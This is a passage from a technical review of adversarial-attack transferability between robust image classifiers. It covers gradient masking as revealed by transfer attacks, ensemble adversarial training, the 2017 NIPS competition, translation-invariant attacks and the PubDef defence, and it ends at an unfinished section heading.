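Attacks made on a standard ResNet-50 rarely transferred to a robust ResNet-50, even though the two networks share an architecture. PGD perturbations made on the standard network fooled it on 100% of images, but fooled the robust network on only two of 500 (0.4%). The best of six specialised transfer attacks fooled the robust network on 2.2%.

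Among the four robust models, PGD succeeded more often, even though the architectures differed. The figures in bold are white-box success rates.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | **32.2%** | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | **14.2%** | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | **42.0%** | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | **32.4%** |

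Transfer attacks between the robust models succeeded on an average of 5.8% of images across the twelve pairings. At the same budget, PGD perturbations made on a standard ResNet-50 fooled three other standard architectures on 2.8% of images. Attacks made on the robust models therefore transferred about twice as often, even though white-box PGD fools these models on only 14% to 42% of images and standard models almost every time.

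Wang, Zheng and colleagues then repeated the test with OPS, an input-transformation attack that had transferred best among standard models. OPS had averaged 14.3% among those models, five times PGD's rate, but it averaged only 5.9% among the robust models, about the same as PGD. They infer that the models' shared weaknesses explain the transfer and that clever attack design adds little.

Alternatively, OPS may still find perturbations that generalise better than PGD's, but too few of them on a network that is hard to fool. It matched PGD on the targets even though it was much weaker on the robust surrogates themselves, where its white-box success was between 4.4% and 17.4%. Liu and colleagues had suggested something similar about attacks refined on standard models. A method that combined PGD's strength on the surrogate with OPS's transfer might beat both.

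### Normalised transfer success

A transferred success rate of 5% means one thing on a target that white-box attacks always defeat and another on a target that they defeat 15% of the time. To allow for this, Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide by the target's own white-box result:

$$\text{normalised transfer success} = \frac{\text{transferred success on the target}}{\text{white-box success on the same target}}$$

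PGD perturbations made on Swin-B fooled ViT-B on 13.6% of images, and white-box PGD fooled ViT-B on 42.0%. The normalised figure is 13.6 / 42.0, or 0.32, so an attacker without any access to ViT-B succeeded about a third as often as one with its weights. For perturbations made on the standard ResNet-50 and tested on the robust one, the figure is 0.4 / 32.2, or about 0.01.

Over the twelve robust pairs, normalised success ranges from 0.10 to 0.32 and averages 0.18. Normalising matters most for ConvNeXt-B, which looks nearly immune in the table because no transferred attack exceeded 2.2% success. White-box PGD reached only 14.2% on that model, so the best transferred attack had a normalised success of 0.15, close to the figures for Swin-B.

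The ratio of transfer success to white-box success depends on the white-box attack used, since a weak one makes the denominator small. OPS perturbations from Swin-B fooled ViT-B on 13.8% of images. Dividing this by the white-box success of OPS, 17.4%, gives 0.79, but dividing it by PGD's 42.0% gives 0.33. The ratio also does not show whether the transferred and white-box attacks succeeded on the same images.

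The highest of the twelve figures, 0.32, is for attacks from Swin-B on ViT-B, two transformers trained by the same group. Attacks from ViT-B were also the strongest that Swin-B faced. With four models this could be chance, but it fits the idea that a shared training recipe and a similar architecture add to whatever weakness robust models have in common. If so, attackers would do best with a public model that closely resembles the target.

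Wang, Zheng and colleagues found a sharper version of the pattern in systems that answer questions about images. They kept the language model fixed and swapped the visual encoder, the network that turns the image into features for the language model. Perturbations from CLIP, a standard encoder, fooled systems with robust encoders on at most 0.6% of images. Perturbations transferred between two of the robust encoders, FARE and SimCLIP, had success rates of 11.6% and 11.8%, or 0.91 and 0.86 after normalisation. Both are adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP, but this shared origin does not seem to explain the higher rates, since CLIP's own perturbations hardly affected either of them.

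### Evidence from earlier experiments

The idea that defended networks share weaknesses dates from the first years of adversarial training. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) trained pairs of 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points, some normally and some against one-step perturbations. They then tested iterated attacks made on one network against another, with perturbations of up to 16/255. Attacks made on a standard network left a defended one with 55.8% accuracy, while attacks made on another defended network left it with 28.5%. The pattern was reversed for standard networks, which had 2.7% accuracy under attacks made on another standard network and 60.1% under attacks made on a defended one.

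One-step attacks did not reveal this vulnerability. A defended network kept 82.7% accuracy against one-step perturbations from another defended network, but only 66.7% against those from a standard network. An evaluator who tried only FGSM would have concluded that defended surrogates were of little use. Na and colleagues suggested that one-step training turns the gradient at the clean image towards weak perturbations, so a single step on a defended surrogate produces a weak attack.

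Their proposed defence, cascade adversarial training, adds iterated perturbations from an already defended network to the training images of a new one. While developing it, they found that the shared weakness faded in deeper networks. A defended target with 110 layers kept 73.2% accuracy against attacks made on a defended surrogate trained the same way and 70.5% against attacks made on a standard one, so the defended surrogate no longer gave the stronger attacks. They thought larger networks have more room to end up in different states. But attacks made on a surrogate with another defence, ensemble adversarial training, cut the same target's accuracy to 27.9%.

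None of these networks was robust in the modern sense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reported 16% accuracy for cascade training under a strong attack with a budget of 0.015, or about 4/255, compared with more than 70% for PGD training. Na and colleagues' results are an early sign of the effect, but they can't show how large it is in robust models.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019) provide better evidence on that point in *When NAS Meets Robustness*. They used automated search to find architectures that suit adversarial training, and called the resulting networks RobNets. In an appendix, they transferred 100-step PGD attacks among six CIFAR-10 architectures, all trained against seven-step PGD and attacked at 8/255. Some of the results for four of them are below.

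| Target | Clean | From a copy of the same architecture | From the five other architectures | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.38% | 54.28% | 54.49–59.37% | 45.10% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 86.43% | 55.68% | 57.89–60.74% | 46.90% |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.72% | 59.34% | 59.96–61.96% | 47.46% |
| RobNet-free | 82.79% | 63.17% | 63.35–66.64% | 52.57% |

For every target, the most damaging surrogate was an independently trained copy of the same architecture. But the best of the other five surrogates came within 2.3 points of it each time, and usually within one, so an attacker who knew the target was adversarially trained would have gained little by also learning its architecture.

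Attacks transferred far better between these networks than between the ImageNet models. White-box PGD lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 33.3 points, and perturbations made on a ResNet-50 lowered it by 23.9, or 72% as much. Across all thirty pairs of different architectures, this share ranges from 53% to 72%, compared with an average of 18% in the ImageNet experiment. Guo and colleagues trained all six networks with the same recipe and attacked them at a larger budget, and all six were convolutional. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also kept only images that every model had classified correctly, which probably removed many of the easiest ones to attack. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, and nobody has separated their effects.

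The transfer analysis in the RobustBench paper supports part of this view and conflicts with another part. Croce and colleagues used FGSM and ten-step PGD at 8/255 to make attacks on the CIFAR-10 models in their library and on several standard networks, then tested the attacks on the other models. Attacks made on any of the robust models transferred about equally well to other robust models. But attacks made on standard models were only slightly less effective against robust models, and transfer was weakest from robust models to standard ones.

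The first of those two exceptions is hard to reconcile with other results. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, robust surrogates did far more damage to robust targets than standard surrogates did at the same budget. On ImageNet, Djilani and colleagues found that switching to robust surrogates raised success against robust targets by 6.42 points on average, and made some attacks on the strongest models up to fifteen times as successful. Most of the evidence therefore favours a robust surrogate for a robust target, and in 2019 *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* already advised evaluators to include a strong adversarially trained model among their surrogates.

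The surrogate apparently does not have to be one of the most robust models. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under AutoAttack, then used representatives from each tenth of the ranking as surrogates to attack the other models. Attacks made on more robust surrogates did not transfer consistently better, although a moderate trend could have been missed with so few representatives.

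### Low success rates and stronger future attacks

A defender could feel fairly safe given the results at a budget of 4/255. The average success rate was 5.8%, or about 29 images in 500, and no surrogate fooled ConvNeXt-B on more than 11. An attacker who needed to get one particular image past the classifier would usually fail, and without access to the target would not know in advance which images would work. The much higher rates that Awad and colleagues reported depended on a budget of 16/255, and a perturbation that large can reduce accuracy without exploiting any weakness the models share.

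Wang, Zheng and colleagues reply that the low rates reflect the limits of current attacks on individual robust models. They argue that perturbations from a stronger attack on one model would also work on the rest, because the models share their sensitivities. As evidence, they cite an attack that was optimised through a single surrogate purifier and defeated a range of others.

One way the transferred rate could rise is for an attack to succeed on more images in the white-box setting, with the same fraction carrying over. For adversarially trained classifiers, this would add little. At a normalised transfer success of 0.18, even another 7.8 points of white-box success, the largest gap Liu and colleagues found between PGD and AutoAttack, would add only about 1.4 points to the transferred rate. The comparison with purifiers is weak for the same reason, because ordinary PGD had ignored the purifier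 altogether and so left a lot of room for a better attack.

Transfer rates could also rise if more of the existing white-box success carried over, and this leaves more room for an increase. White-box PGD succeeds on an average of 30.2% of images across the four robust classifiers, about five times the transferred rate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues allowed only one surrogate per attack, but a real attacker could optimise a perturbation against several public robust models at once. The CIFAR-10 results of Guo and colleagues also show that robust networks can share well over half of their measured weakness. The prediction of much higher rates is therefore plausible, though it depends more on better transfer than on stronger white-box attacks.

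In the ImageNet experiments, surrogates and targets all recognised the same thousand classes. A company's private classifier might use its own categories and photographs, and neither group tested whether robust models still share weaknesses under those conditions.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues want defenders to aim for what they call vulnerability diversity, for example by training a model so that its gradients differ from those of other robust models, but they do not train such a model themselves. Results from the 110-layer networks of Na and colleagues suggest that defended models can end up with different vulnerabilities without being trained to differ, though one of those networks was still highly vulnerable to attacks made on a surrogate with a related defence. A defender who makes a private model differ from one public model may still leave it open to attacks made on another.

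## The view that transfer attacks chiefly expose false robustness

Some researchers are mainly interested in how a transferred attack's success rate compares with that of a white-box attack on the same classifier. A sound white-box attack should do at least as well as a transferred one, so a transferred attack that does better is a sign of gradient masking. On this view, transferred attacks are mainly useful for identifying defences that look robust but are not.

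### How masked gradients mislead an attack

A made-up example with a single pixel value shows the problem. Suppose the attacker may change the value by up to 16 levels in either direction, and the target's loss after a change of $t$ levels is

$$\ell(t) = \begin{cases} 0.1 - 0.01\,t & \text{if } t \le 1 \\ 0.09 + 0.3\,(t-1) & \text{if } t > 1 \end{cases}$$

At the clean image the loss is 0.1, so the classifier gives the correct label a probability of about 90%. The slope there is −0.01, so FGSM lowers the pixel value by 16. The loss rises only to 0.26, and the correct label still has a probability of 77%. PGD takes smaller steps but ends at the same pixel value. If the attacker had raised the value by 16 instead, the loss would have been 4.59 and the probability of the correct label about 1%.

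A surrogate without the defence might have a loss that increases with $t$. Its gradient has the opposite sign, so the attacker raises the value by 16, moves past the small dip next to the image and fools the target.

A flat loss surface protects the target in the same way. If the gradient for a pixel is zero, or too small for the computer to represent, its sign is also zero and the attack does not change that pixel. The loss still rises steeply elsewhere, and an attacker can find those regions by using a surrogate with usable gradients.

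Gradient masking is the more likely explanation when a transfer attack beats a white-box attack by a large margin and the gap remains after the evaluator gives the white-box attack more steps and several random starting points. A small gap does not prove masking, because PGD can miss adversarial perturbations even on an undefended network, as it did on the wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the standard way.

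### Early cases on handwritten digits

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues reported two early cases of gradient masking. They trained their surrogate on labels that they got by querying the target, so their attacker had more contact with the target than a strict transferred attack allows. They then ran FGSM on both networks. These are the success rates against MNIST classifiers that had trained on FGSM perturbations, with budgets on a scale from 0 to 1:

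| Budget in training | Budget in attack | White-box | From the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

After training on perturbations of 0.15, the classifier was almost four times as vulnerable to the surrogate's perturbations at 0.3 as to those from its own gradients. After training at 0.3, both attacks nearly always failed at that budget, and Papernot and colleagues concluded that training on larger perturbations stops the black-box attack. Results from FGSM alone are weak evidence for that conclusion. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues trained an MNIST network against a one-step attack with a random start. The network classified more than 90% of images correctly under that attack, but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

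Papernot and colleagues also tested defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened class probabilities of an earlier network. FGSM did poorly when they ran it on the distilled network, but perturbations from an undistilled surrogate succeeded at every softening level they tried. They attributed this to distillation shrinking the gradients around the training images while leaving most of the wrong predictions in place.

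In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner argued that a real defence has to stop perturbations from transferring, since an attacker could otherwise create them on a surrogate model that is easier to attack and use them against the defended one. They found that perturbations transfer more often if the surrogate misclassifies them with high confidence, and they used such perturbations to fool distilled networks.

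A survey from the same year, *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), went further and concluded that transfer can evade any defence that masks gradients without correcting the underlying errors. That claim is too broad, because the attacker still needs a surrogate whose gradients can be used to find inputs that the target misclassifies.

### One-step adversarial training on ImageNet

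The best-known case began with an attempt to apply adversarial training to ImageNet. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an Inception v3 network on batches of 32 images. They used a one-step attack to add perturbations of random size, up to 16/255, to half of each batch.

They did not use FGSM because it has a flaw they called label leaking. FGSM needs the correct label to compute its perturbation, and a network can learn to read the label back from the pattern. One network trained on FGSM images classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 87.0% of images under FGSM at 16/255, so the attack was helping it. Kurakin and colleagues switched to an attack that steps towards the class the network considers least likely:

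$$x^{adv} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y_{LL})\big)$$

Here $y_{LL}$ is the least likely class, so the perturbation no longer depends on the correct label.

Under a one-step attack at 16/255, adversarial training raised accuracy from 29.5% to 73.9%, close to the clean accuracy of 77.6%. Under the iterated version of the attack, accuracy was 1.5% with adversarial training and 0.7% without it. Kurakin and colleagues found no benefit from training on iterated perturbations instead.

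"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" suggested that its defended network might still resist black-box attackers, because iterated perturbations rarely transferred. Of the FGSM perturbations that fooled one standard Inception v3, 56% also fooled a second copy trained from a different random start, compared with 13% for the iterated least-likely-class attack. An attacker without the weights would therefore do better with a one-step attack such as FGSM, which the defended network seemed to resist. But the test of that resistance used one-step perturbations computed from the defended network's own gradients.

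Tramèr and colleagues tested the same network with one-step perturbations from other networks. They also trained an Inception ResNet v2, a larger related network, in the same way. The table gives error rates at 16/256 on 10,000 images, including those the target misclassified without any attack.

| Target | White-box | From four other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v4, standard | 60.2% | 30.9–39.2% |
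| Inception v3, standard | 69.6% | 35.1–43.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 50.7% | 30.8–38.0% |
| Inception v3, one-step training | 26.6% | 35.2–36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step training | 21.4% | 25.7–31.0% |

The white-box attack was by far the strongest attack on the standard networks but the weakest on the adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained Inception v3 had an error rate of 22.0% on clean images. Attacks using its own gradients raised that by 4.6 points, while attacks using the gradients of the standard Inception v4 raised it by 14.3 points, about three times as much.

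Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained networks were also weaker against the standard ones. There would be less reason to expect this if training had only made the networks harder to fool. Tramèr and colleagues argued that training had made the attack worse. One-step adversarial training minimises the loss at a single point, $x^{adv}$, whose location depends on the network's weights. A network can lower this loss by becoming robust or by distorting its loss surface so that the gradient leads to a harmless point. They called the second outcome a degenerate minimum.

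Measurements by Tramèr and colleagues support this. The one-step attack reached about 19% of an iterated attack's loss on the standard Inception v3, and about 7% on the adversarially trained version. The average gradient was larger after training (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss surface had become jagged rather than flat. When they plotted the loss around individual images, they found sharp curvature close to the image and a steep rise in the direction of another Inception network's gradient.

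A white-box attacker can get past this kind of masking with little computation. Tramèr and colleagues moved each image a short way in a random direction before computing the single gradient, which raised the adversarially trained Inception v3's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack that took two gradient steps produced an error of 58.3%, so the gradient at the clean image gave a less useful first step than a random direction did.

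### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues proposed taking the perturbations from networks that training could not change. Ensemble adversarial training works as follows:

1. The trainer collects a few standard networks that have finished training and freezes their weights.
2. For each batch, the trainer picks a source at random, either one of the frozen networks or the network in training.
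3. The trainer computes one-step least-likely-class perturbations on that source and applies them to half of the batch.
4. The network in training takes an ordinary update on the mixed batch, with the correct labels.

When the perturbations come from a frozen network, the network in training can lower its loss only by classifying the perturbed images correctly, not by spoiling the gradient. The method adds little computation per batch, because the trainer can compute the frozen networks' gradients in advance. However, the Inception v3 models took about 280 passes through the data to converge, compared with 187 for ordinary one-step training.

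The three networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained this way became standard targets for transfer attacks. The digit in the first two names is the number of sources of perturbations, including the network being trained.

| Usual name | Network in training | Frozen sources |
|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3ens3 | Inception v3 | Inception v3, ResNet-50 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | Inception v3 | Inception v3, ResNet-50, Inception ResNet v2 |
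| IncRes-v2ens | Inception ResNet v2 | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 |

Tramèr and colleagues tested them by running five attacks on each of three networks not used in training, and on the three together. The last column gives the error rate under the most effective of these 20 transferred attacks.

| Target | Clean | White-box, one step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, one-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
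| Inc-v3ens3 | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| IncRes-v2ens | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The new models did better against transferred attacks and worse against white-box ones, as would be expected if they masked less. Adding a fourth source to the Inception v3 model reduced the worst error on transferred attacks by only 0.6 points, while white-box error rose by 13.3 points. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from separating the perturbations from the network being trained, and little from the variety of perturbations.

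None of the three models resists a multi-step white-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that the models' error rates were similar to those of the one-step Inception v3, which had 1.5% accuracy under the iterated attack at 16/255 when Kurakin and colleagues tested it. Tramèr's group considered this weakness acceptable for a hidden classifier as long as multi-step perturbations seldom transferred. They also proved a bound on the error from an unseen attack, but it holds only if that attack is not much stronger on average than those used in training.

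### The 2017 competition and translation-invariant attacks

The models soon faced other people's attacks in a contest that Google Brain organised for the NIPS machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest, in which teams could enter attacks or defences. The attacks had to work without querying the defences, and a defence's score was its average accuracy against all the attacks.

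According to Tramèr and colleagues, IncRes-v2ens came first of 70 entries in the first development round, scoring 95.3% to the runner-up's 89.9%. The organisers had chosen easy images, on which IncRes-v2ens had 97.9% accuracy without any attack. Tramèr and colleagues then released the model, and most of the final entries used it as their base. The final winner, a denoiser, also averaged 95.3%, but at least one attack cut its accuracy to 11.8%. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy randomly perturbed images before passing them to IncRes-v2ens, and kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack.

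Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, showed how little these scores guaranteed. They had noticed that defended networks rely on different parts of an image from standard ones, so a perturbation that depends closely on one standard network's gradient tends to fail. They therefore looked for a perturbation that works on many shifted copies of the image at once:

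$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, L\big(f(T_{ij}(x')), y\big)$$

$T_{ij}$ shifts the image by $i$ pixels one way and $j$ the other, and the weights $w_{ij}$ are smaller for larger shifts. With shifts of up to seven pixels in every direction, each step would require 225 gradients. Convolutional networks respond in nearly the same way to an image and to a slightly shifted copy, so Dong and colleagues computed one gradient and blurred it with a 15-by-15 kernel $W$ made from the weights:

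$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(W * \nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

They used a budget of 16/255 and four standard surrogates: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and a 152-layer ResNet. DIM in the table is MI-FGSM with random resizing and padding.

| Attack | Inc-v3ens3 | Inc-v3ens4 | IncRes-v2ens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM from Inception v3 | 20.5% | 17.4% | 9.5% |
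| The same, with blurred gradients | 35.8% | 35.1% | 25.8% |
| MI-FGSM from all four | 50.5% | 48.3% | 32.8% |
| DIM from all four | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| DIM from all four, with blurred gradients | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |

The surrogates included two architectures that Tramèr and colleagues had used as frozen sources of training perturbations. Training on one-step perturbations from such a network evidently gives little protection against a better attack computed on a similar one. Dong and colleagues also gained a great deal from attacking several networks together, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had found this no stronger than attacking them separately.

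An iterated white-box attack damages the three models even more than the transferred attacks do, as expected, so these results do not show masking in the strict sense. The models had appeared to resist transferred attacks only because they had been tested with weaker ones.

### The rule for evaluators

By 2018, there were enough cases to make comparing transfer attacks with white-box attacks a routine check. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed better performance by black-box attacks, which include transfer attacks, among five signs that a defence is hiding its gradients. The other signs are that one-step attacks beat iterated ones, random sampling finds adversarial images when gradient attacks do not, a larger perturbation budget does not raise the success rate, and even an unlimited budget does not produce 100% success. They warned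 that these signs may not cover every case. Of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, they found that seven relied on hidden gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partially.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, had already failed the transfer check in its inventors' own results. The defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Most small changes to the pixel leave the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The inventors combined the defence with adversarial training and designed a white-box attack for it. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to about 8/255, the model kept 80% accuracy under this attack but only 67% under perturbations transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model.

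Athalye and colleagues then repaired the white-box attack. They ran each image through the real encoding but computed the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp. Accuracy fell to 30%, well below the roughly 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The transferred attack had revealed a problem, but only 13 of the 50 points by which the first white-box test had overstated the model's accuracy. An evaluator who finds a reversal therefore needs to build a better white-box attack.

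*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* included the comparison in a checklist in 2019. It recommends using a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, trained on the same data, and perturbations that make the surrogate misclassify images with high confidence. If the defence adds layers to an existing network, the evaluator should also attack the network without those layers. Computing perturbations that fool several surrogates at once is even more effective.

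The checklist also includes comparing attacks image by image, because averages can hide a failure. Suppose a white-box attack fools 400 of 1,000 images and a transferred attack fools 300. The white-box attack has the higher success rate, as expected, but if it missed 50 of the 300 images that the transferred attack fooled, at least 450 images are vulnerable. Robust accuracy is then at most 55%, not the 60% measured with the white-box attack alone. The evaluator should investigate why the white-box attack failed on those 50 images.

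### A robust model combined with a standard one

AutoAttack's query-based component has made crude masking easier to catch, but a more recent case is subtler. One of the nine leaderboard models that Djilani and colleagues tested in 2024 nonlinearly mixes the outputs of a robust Swin-L and a standard ConvNeXt V2 to recover some of the clean accuracy that robust models lose. It ranked second on the leaderboard with 58.50% robust accuracy, about a point behind the best model. AutoAttack's success rate against it was 25.48%, slightly lower than against any of the other eight.

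The ranking changed under transferred attacks. The combined model did worse than networks with plain adversarial training, even though those networks had leaderboard scores at least 20 points lower. This happened with MI-FGSM, with four other transferred attacks that build on it or alter the surrogate's gradients, and with GHOST and the query-assisted BASES, which Djilani and colleagues classed separately. The pattern persisted at 8/255 and 16/255, and when the attacks ran for more steps.

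Djilani and colleagues suspect that the standard half makes the model vulnerable to transferred attacks. Their surrogates were also standard models, so the perturbations would probably fool that half, and its confident wrong answer could then outweigh the robust half's correct one. AutoAttack has to defeat both halves together, which may be harder than fooling the standard half alone. This explanation is plausible but untested. A simple check would be to run the transferred attacks on each half separately.

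This is weaker evidence against the defence than the thermometer result. Djilani and colleagues do not claim that any transferred attack beat AutoAttack on the combined model, so its leaderboard score may be accurate. The plainly trained networks misclassified only about 1% to 3% of images under these seven attacks, so a model can do worse than they did and still resist most transferred perturbations. The case still shows that a defender who keeps the weights secret could choose the wrong model by relying on white-box rank alone.

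### When a transferred attack fails

A transferred attack that beats a white-box attack by a wide margin shows that the white-box result is unreliable, but a failed transfer does not show that the target is robust, because the surrogate may have been a poor choice. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that transfer success depends heavily on how similar the surrogate and the target are. Many evaluators attack the original network and test the perturbations on the same network with a defence added, so the defence can pass by moving the weaknesses without removing them.

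The type of attack matters as well as the surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues exposed the gradient masking in one-step adversarial training by using one-step perturbations from other networks; iterated perturbations transferred less well. Against Na and colleagues' defended networks, iterated attacks transferred better than one-step ones. An evaluator who tried only the less effective kind of attack could therefore have judged either defence robust.

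Even a varied set of attacks can miss a serious weakness. Tramèr and colleagues tried 20 transferred attacks on IncRes-v2ens, and none produced an error rate above 27.0%, compared with 20.2% on clean images. Two years later, Dong and colleagues fooled the same model on 78.0% of images, again using only standard surrogates and a perturbation budget of about the same size.

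## The view that classifiers should be trained against transferred attacks directly

Tramèr and colleagues accepted that their networks would fail against strong white-box attacks, because they intended the networks for owners who keep the weights hidden. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) base their defence, *PubDef*, on the same trade-off. An owner can keep the weights secret, return only a label instead of class scores, limit queries and watch for suspicious series of queries. None of this stops someone who computes a perturbation on a downloaded model and submits the perturbed image once. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore protect against each threat separately, and use training only against transferred attacks.

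They also object that worst-case training lowers accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, their undefended network was 96.3% accurate and the best comparable adversarially trained one 85.3%. On ImageNet, the figures were 80.4% and 63.0%. Users lose this accuracy whether or not anyone attacks, and part of the protection they get in return is against an attacker who has the weights.

### PubDef's threat model and game

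Sitawarin and colleagues assume an attacker who has full access to every public model for the same task but cannot train or fine-tune a network, perhaps because suitable images are not public or because training would cost more than the attack could earn. The attacker may submit adversarial images to the target but cannot run a query-based attack. Sitawarin and colleagues call this a "weaker" threat model than the usual ones, including the ordinary transferred attack, in which the attacker may train a surrogate. They predict that it will be the most common in practice because it is the cheapest, but they do not base this on a count of real attacks.

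An attacker with $s$ public models and $a$ attack algorithms has $s \cdot a$ pairs to choose from, and the choice can be treated as a move in a game against the defender. In the simplest version, the defender trains one network against each pair and picks among them at random. Sitawarin and colleagues solved this game for four public models and PGD. Each network resisted the surrogate it had trained against but did worse on the others, and the defender's accuracy was 73.0% when both sides played optimally. A single network trained against all four surrogates had between 90.4% and 96.3% accuracy against each.

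That second version of the game has no known efficient solution, so PubDef approximates one by minimising

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{s \cdot a} \pi_i \, L\big(f_\theta(x^{adv}_i), y\big) \Big]$$

Here $x^{adv}_i$ is the image perturbed by the $i$-th pair, and $\pi_i$ is the weight on that pair. As in PubDef's forerunner, ensemble adversarial training, the perturbations do not depend on θ, so the trainer can compute them all beforehand. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 passes through the data take about as much computation as 26 passes of adversarial training.

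They tried several ways of setting the weights, such as weighting all pairs equally, using only the most damaging ones, or weighting each in proportion to its recent loss. Picking one pair at random for each step worked about as well as any other method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with a hundred classes). On ImageNet, it gave 58.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 63.0% for weights based on the loss.

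### Which surrogates to train against

Training against every public model would be expensive, so the defender needs a small but varied selection. Sitawarin and colleagues found that a surrogate's training mattered more than its architecture. They sorted public models into four groups:

- standard models;
- models adversarially trained with the usual limit on each pixel value;
- models adversarially trained with an ℓ2 limit, which applies to the perturbation's overall size;
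- models trained to cope with corruptions such as noise and blur.

PubDef uses one model from each group, or three in total for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where public ℓ2 models were scarce. The defender starts with the most robust model in each defended group and any standard model, then checks the target against attacks from all the public models. If another model in a group produces a more damaging attack than the chosen one, the defender uses that model instead. PGD is the only attack algorithm used in training.

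The corruption and ℓ2 groups mattered most. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the worst attack was 88.6% with all four groups, 83.4% without the standard model and 80.6% without the ordinary robust one. It dropped to 60.1% without the ℓ2 model and 56.9% without the corruption-trained one. Training on all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered accuracy on clean images by about one point.

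### Results on 264 attacks

Sitawarin and colleagues tested each target with 11 attack algorithms on 24 public models, half standard and half defended. The table gives accuracy under the most damaging of these 264 pairs. The adversarially trained networks are the best RobustBench models that share PubDef's architecture, which is a WideResNet-34-10 for the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

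| Dataset | Images | No defence | Adversarial training | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 96.3% | 85.3% | 96.1% |
| | Attacked | 0.0% | 68.8% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean | 81.5% | 68.8% | 76.2% |
| | Attacked | 0.0% | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | Clean | 80.4% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
| | Attacked | 0.0% | 36.2% | 63.0% |

The comparison is probably unfair to adversarial training on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On both datasets, the adversarially trained network also seems to be among the surrogates, so the worst "transferred" attack on it may have been a white-box one. The ImageNet result fits this explanation, since 36.2% is close to the 34.96% that RobustBench reports for its ResNet-50 under white-box attack. An owner who trained a private network by the same method should do better. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran tests at 4/255, PGD perturbations from each of the other robust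 models fooled a RobustBench ResNet-50 on at most 7.4% of images. The comparison is cleaner on CIFAR-10, where PubDef still leads by almost 20 points.

The figures in the table are also for an attacker who uses the same pair for every image. The threat model allows an attacker to submit several versions of an image, and such an attacker would succeed if any one of them worked. Accuracy against that attacker could not be higher than these figures and would probably be lower.

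PubDef did well against attacks it had not trained on. Its worst-case accuracy was lower on the full set of 264 pairs than on the handful used in training, by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. Combining surrogates did not strengthen the attacks on PubDef, although it had helped Dong and colleagues a lot. Attacks generated against groups of four public models left PubDef with at least 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so they were weaker than the best attack generated against a single model.

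The "unseen" surrogates were not entirely unseen, however, because the defender had checked all 24 when deciding on swaps. The check led to no swap on CIFAR-10, but it did affect the choice on the other two datasets. Sitawarin and colleagues also drew the training models at random, which is a fairer test of how the defense handles unfamiliar surrogates. When they drew one model from each group, CIFAR-10 accuracy under the worst attack averaged 77.3%, still above the adversarially trained network's 68.8%. When the draw could miss a group, the average was 62.9%.

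### Ensembles with different weaknesses

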